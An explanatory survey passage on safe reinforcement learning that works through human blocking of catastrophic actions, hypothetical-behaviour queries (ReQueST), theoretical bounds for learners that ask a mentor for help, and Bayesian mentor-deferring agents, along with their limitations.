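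In *Road Runner*, deaths fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000 but did not stop. The character can die in many ways, and the learner found situations in which the Blocker failed to block a fatal move. The Blocker had also learned from a beginner's mistakes, and a more skilled player gets into different situations. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further sessions as the learner's behavior changes.

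Watching all 100 million steps of a long training run at ten steps per second would take a person about 2,800 hours. A Blocker avoids most of this work, but it needs examples of each kind of danger. If a learner attempts a certain deadly move once in 100,000 steps, a 4.5-hour session at that speed would include only one or two examples, and collecting more would take more sessions and more labor. The researchers estimated that their method would need years of human time for some other Atari games.

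They had also chosen catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Many harms must be prevented earlier. A player who loses a point in *Pong* may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames before, and an overseer would need to understand the game well to block that mistake.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) reports that recent methods for training real robots generally rely on a human operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and provide the correction. One of these methods, RLIF, treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the operator's correction doesn't have to be nearly optimal. *UniIntervene++* instead trains a second learner alongside the robot's policy to decide when to intervene and provide the correction, with human takeover as a fallback.

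### Asking about behavior that has not happened

A person can also judge an action that exists only in a model. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, call their version of this ReQueST. The learner first trains a model of its environment, then uses it to generate short imaginary sequences of behavior. A person labels each step in a sequence as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of neural networks learns to predict the labels. The learner looks for four kinds of behavior:

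- behavior on which the networks disagree most
- behavior they rate highest, which can reveal bad behavior that they mistake for good
- behavior they rate lowest, which adds examples of unsafe states
- behavior least like anything the person has already labeled

For each kind, it searches for the sequence τ with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J scores the sequence on the chosen criterion, and p is the sequence's probability under the model. A larger λ makes the sequences more realistic. The person keeps labeling until the networks' ratings of good and unsafe behavior look right, and the learner acts on those ratings only after that.

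In one test, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a map and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. During training it started far from the trap, so methods limited to questions about its real behavior gave it no information about the trap. An agent trained with those methods failed in 75% of runs when it later started on the far side of the trap. With ReQueST, the networks correctly classified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap.

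Setting λ low was critical for this test, which let the queries place the agent anywhere on the map, including places it could not reach. In a car-racing game, where unrealistic images are hard to judge, the most realistic sequences worked best. All the labels came from programs that knew the correct answers, so the experiments did not include human mistakes.

The queries harm nobody, but collecting data for the model might. Reddy and colleagues trained their models largely on random actions, which can lead to unsafe states. They point out that the same model can serve many later tasks, and that safe demonstrations could replace the random actions. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) reports that ReQueST involved about a tenth as many unsafe events as ordinary reinforcement learning in a 3D environment. The number could fall close to zero if the people collecting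 the data avoid unsafe behavior, or if the data come from tasks they are already doing. The method requires people to recognize unsafe or nearly unsafe states. The paper leaves its use on real robots an open question.

A model can also fail to generate some dangerous situations. If all its data come from buildings without stairs, it will probably never generate a picture of a robot at the top of a staircase, so nobody will be able to label one.

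### Why the chance of staying safe multiplies

None of these experiments shows how often a learner must ask for help to stay safe over a long run. Plaut and colleagues study this mathematically in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, their learner sees a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Let μ(x, a) be the probability that action a causes no catastrophe in situation x, given that none has happened so far. The probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of these values across all steps.

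A learner that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Raising that chance to 99% requires each step to be about 99.999% safe. The usual standard in learning theory, that the average loss per step should shrink toward zero, is therefore too weak. A learner that makes 1,000 serious mistakes in a million steps has a tiny average loss, but any of those mistakes could be fatal.

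The learner never observes μ, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns from the mentor's answers and from an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations. The left side is the difference in safety between following the mentor's advice for x and using the advice for x′ instead. If L is 0.02 and the situations are 0.5 apart, using the advice for x′ adds at most one percentage point of risk.

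Unlike the slope limit in SafeOpt, this formula allows x to be much more dangerous than x′, because it compares two actions in one situation. If the mentor would brake in both x and x′, the left side is zero.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how the learner describes its situation. A 3-millimeter spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1-millimeter one. If the risk rose sharply above 3 millimeters, a description that recorded only size would make the two spots look too similar. The description would also have to record whether each spot is larger than 3 millimeters.

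### How often a learner has to ask

The earlier example of a million-step run showed that a learner that asks on a shrinking share of its steps can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with local generalization and a perfectly safe mentor. This remains true if the learner knows L and every situation it will meet.

In the proof's worst case, the number of independent sections must grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. If the two were equal, each wrong action would carry a risk of at most L/(2T), and a learner that was wrong every time would still survive with a probability of about e^(−L/2), or 61% when L is 1. There must also be far more sections than questions, so that the learner has to guess in most sections.

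Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of answers. For example, rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than c meters" have a VC dimension of 1. For a single distance, some values of c lead to braking and others don't, but no value leads to braking for the farther of two obstacles and not the nearer one. In the worst-case construction, the dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

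The theorem requires either of two conditions:

- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the situations don't concentrate too heavily in any small part of the range.
- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the number of mistakes that even an opponent choosing the situations could force.

Under either condition, the learner's extra risk over the whole run, compared with the mentor's, approaches zero as T grows. The share of steps on which it asks also approaches zero.

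### The decision to act or ask

A 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, gives a more general proof and a slightly different algorithm. The learner keeps a list of possible policies, each with a weight, and does the following at each step:

1. It proposes an action, choosing at random according to the weights.
2. It looks through its record of earlier answers for the nearest situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
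3. If that situation is more than ε away, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the answer to its record.
4. Otherwise it takes the action it proposed.

The learner also asks the mentor for an answer on a small random share of steps, and lowers the weight of any of its policies that disagree with that answer.

Suppose a car's situation is a single number, the distance to an obstacle on a scale from 0 to 1, and the run lasts 10,000 steps. The paper's settings then make ε 0.01 and the random share 10%. At 0.412, the car proposes to drive on. If the mentor once chose to drive on at 0.405, the car does so too, because that situation is only 0.007 away. If the nearest place the mentor chose to drive on was 0.450, the car asks the mentor. It asks even if the mentor chose to brake at 0.411, because that choice gives no information about whether driving on is safe.

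The distance check ensures that each mistake adds at most L·ε of risk, or one percentage point if L is 1. The weighted list limits the number of mistakes. The total extra risk is at most the product of these two limits, which shrinks as the run gets longer and ε gets smaller.

The bound on the total extra risk shrinks slowly, though. If L and the VC dimension are both 1, situations are evenly spread and constant factors are ignored, the bound is about 1 for 10,000 steps, which guarantees nothing. It falls to about 0.19 for 100 million steps and 0.03 for a trillion.

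### Earning reward when mistakes are permanent

A learner could be as safe as a cautious mentor and still accomplish nothing. The 2025 paper therefore extends the result to MDPs with irreversible dynamics, infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. In Heaven or Hell, a learner that chose hell while its mentor chose heaven would lose a point on every step after the first.

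The same algorithm works without changes. Local generalization now also applies to the probabilities of moving between states, so using advice from a similar state can only slightly change where the learner ends up. Plaut and colleagues split the lost reward into a part due to worse actions and a part due to reaching worse states than the mentor would. The reward for a single step is at most 1, so the total loss over T steps is at most T + 1 times the bound on extra risk. If that bound is 1% over a million steps, the learner loses at most about 10,000 in reward, or 1% of the maximum.

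Both the lost reward and the number of questions grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The table ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

| n | Exponent | Share of a million steps with a question | Run length at which the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3.2% | 100 million steps |
| 3 | 0.875 | 18% | 10¹⁶ steps |
| 10 | 0.955 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |

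The exponent rises because the learner needs a mentor's answer near every situation it might meet. If an answer is useful up to a distance of about 0.1, ten may cover a line of length 1, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs around 10 billion. Ortner and Ryabko found exactly the same exponent in 2012 for learners that can recover from every mistake, as Plaut and colleagues note, so danger is apparently not the cause. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with recorded data to reduce the number of questions, and acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

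### Bayesian learners that ask

Other researchers give the learner a prior over possible environments instead of using distances. In an algorithm that Kosoy published in 2019, the learner takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. The learner can still outperform the mentor. If a safe mentor takes the best route only 1% of the time, the learner has a 95% chance of seeing that route within about 300 demonstrations, and can then use it every time. But if the learner sees the mentor make a dangerous mistake even once, the rule allows the learner to repeat it.

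Kosoy's guarantee assumes finitely many states and possible environments. The possible loss grows in proportion to the number of states, which is a problem for a robot that never sees exactly the same state twice.

The Mentee agent of Cohen and colleagues works with any environment that has computable probabilities. It keeps one set of beliefs about the environment and another about the mentor's policy. At each step it estimates how much these beliefs would change if the mentor took over for a while. The larger the expected change, the more likely the agent is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

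Mentee's prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. Its expected reward eventually at least matches what the mentor could earn from the same position. An agent that has already fallen into a trap can still meet this standard, just as it can still be asymptotically optimal. Kosoy uses a stricter comparison that counts the loss from falling in, as do Plaut and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that poor generalization could still destroy the agent when it acts on its own beliefs.

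Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and scored higher than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

Cohen and colleagues think blocking, as in *Trial without Error*, is the better method when the mentor can recognize every dangerous action. But a mentor may avoid a danger without being able to recognize it. For example, a pilot who always follows a checklist may not know which changes to its order would be fatal. Such a pilot would be a good mentor to copy but could fail to recognize a dangerous proposal.

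### What the guarantees leave out

All these results measure the learner against its mentor, so a learner that perfectly matches a mentor who is 99.9% safe at each step will probably not survive 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to avoid the application. They also assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, but a tired operator may approve an action at midnight that they would have rejected in the morning.

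The theory assumes that the mentor answers before anything else happens. If a person needs two seconds to understand a question, a self-driving car moving at 20 meters per second has to ask 40 meters earlier, perhaps before it can see the hazard. A Mars rover can usually stop and wait for an answer from Earth, but an airplane can't stop in flight. A learner that asks for help therefore needs something safe to do while it waits. Automatic teachers like those in PI-SRL can answer at once, but their advice is limited to what their designers built in.

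The learner must also recognize when a situation is unfamiliar. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues doesn't require the value of L, but it requires perfect measurements of distance, which they compare to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, a major unsolved problem. Suppose a medical program describes patients by age, temperature and blood tests, and a doctor has prescribed penicillin for one patient. The next patient has exactly the same values but is allergic to penicillin. The distance between the two is zero, so the program prescribes the drug without asking the doctor. Local generalization fails here for every value of L because the formula allows no loss of safety at zero distance, so the patient data must include the allergy.

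Plaut and colleagues suggest that a learner with no mentor to ask could learn from bad experiences that stop short of catastrophe, as people often become more careful about food after a serious case of food poisoning. Their current theory doesn't cover this, because in it the learner gets information about danger only from the mentor's answers.
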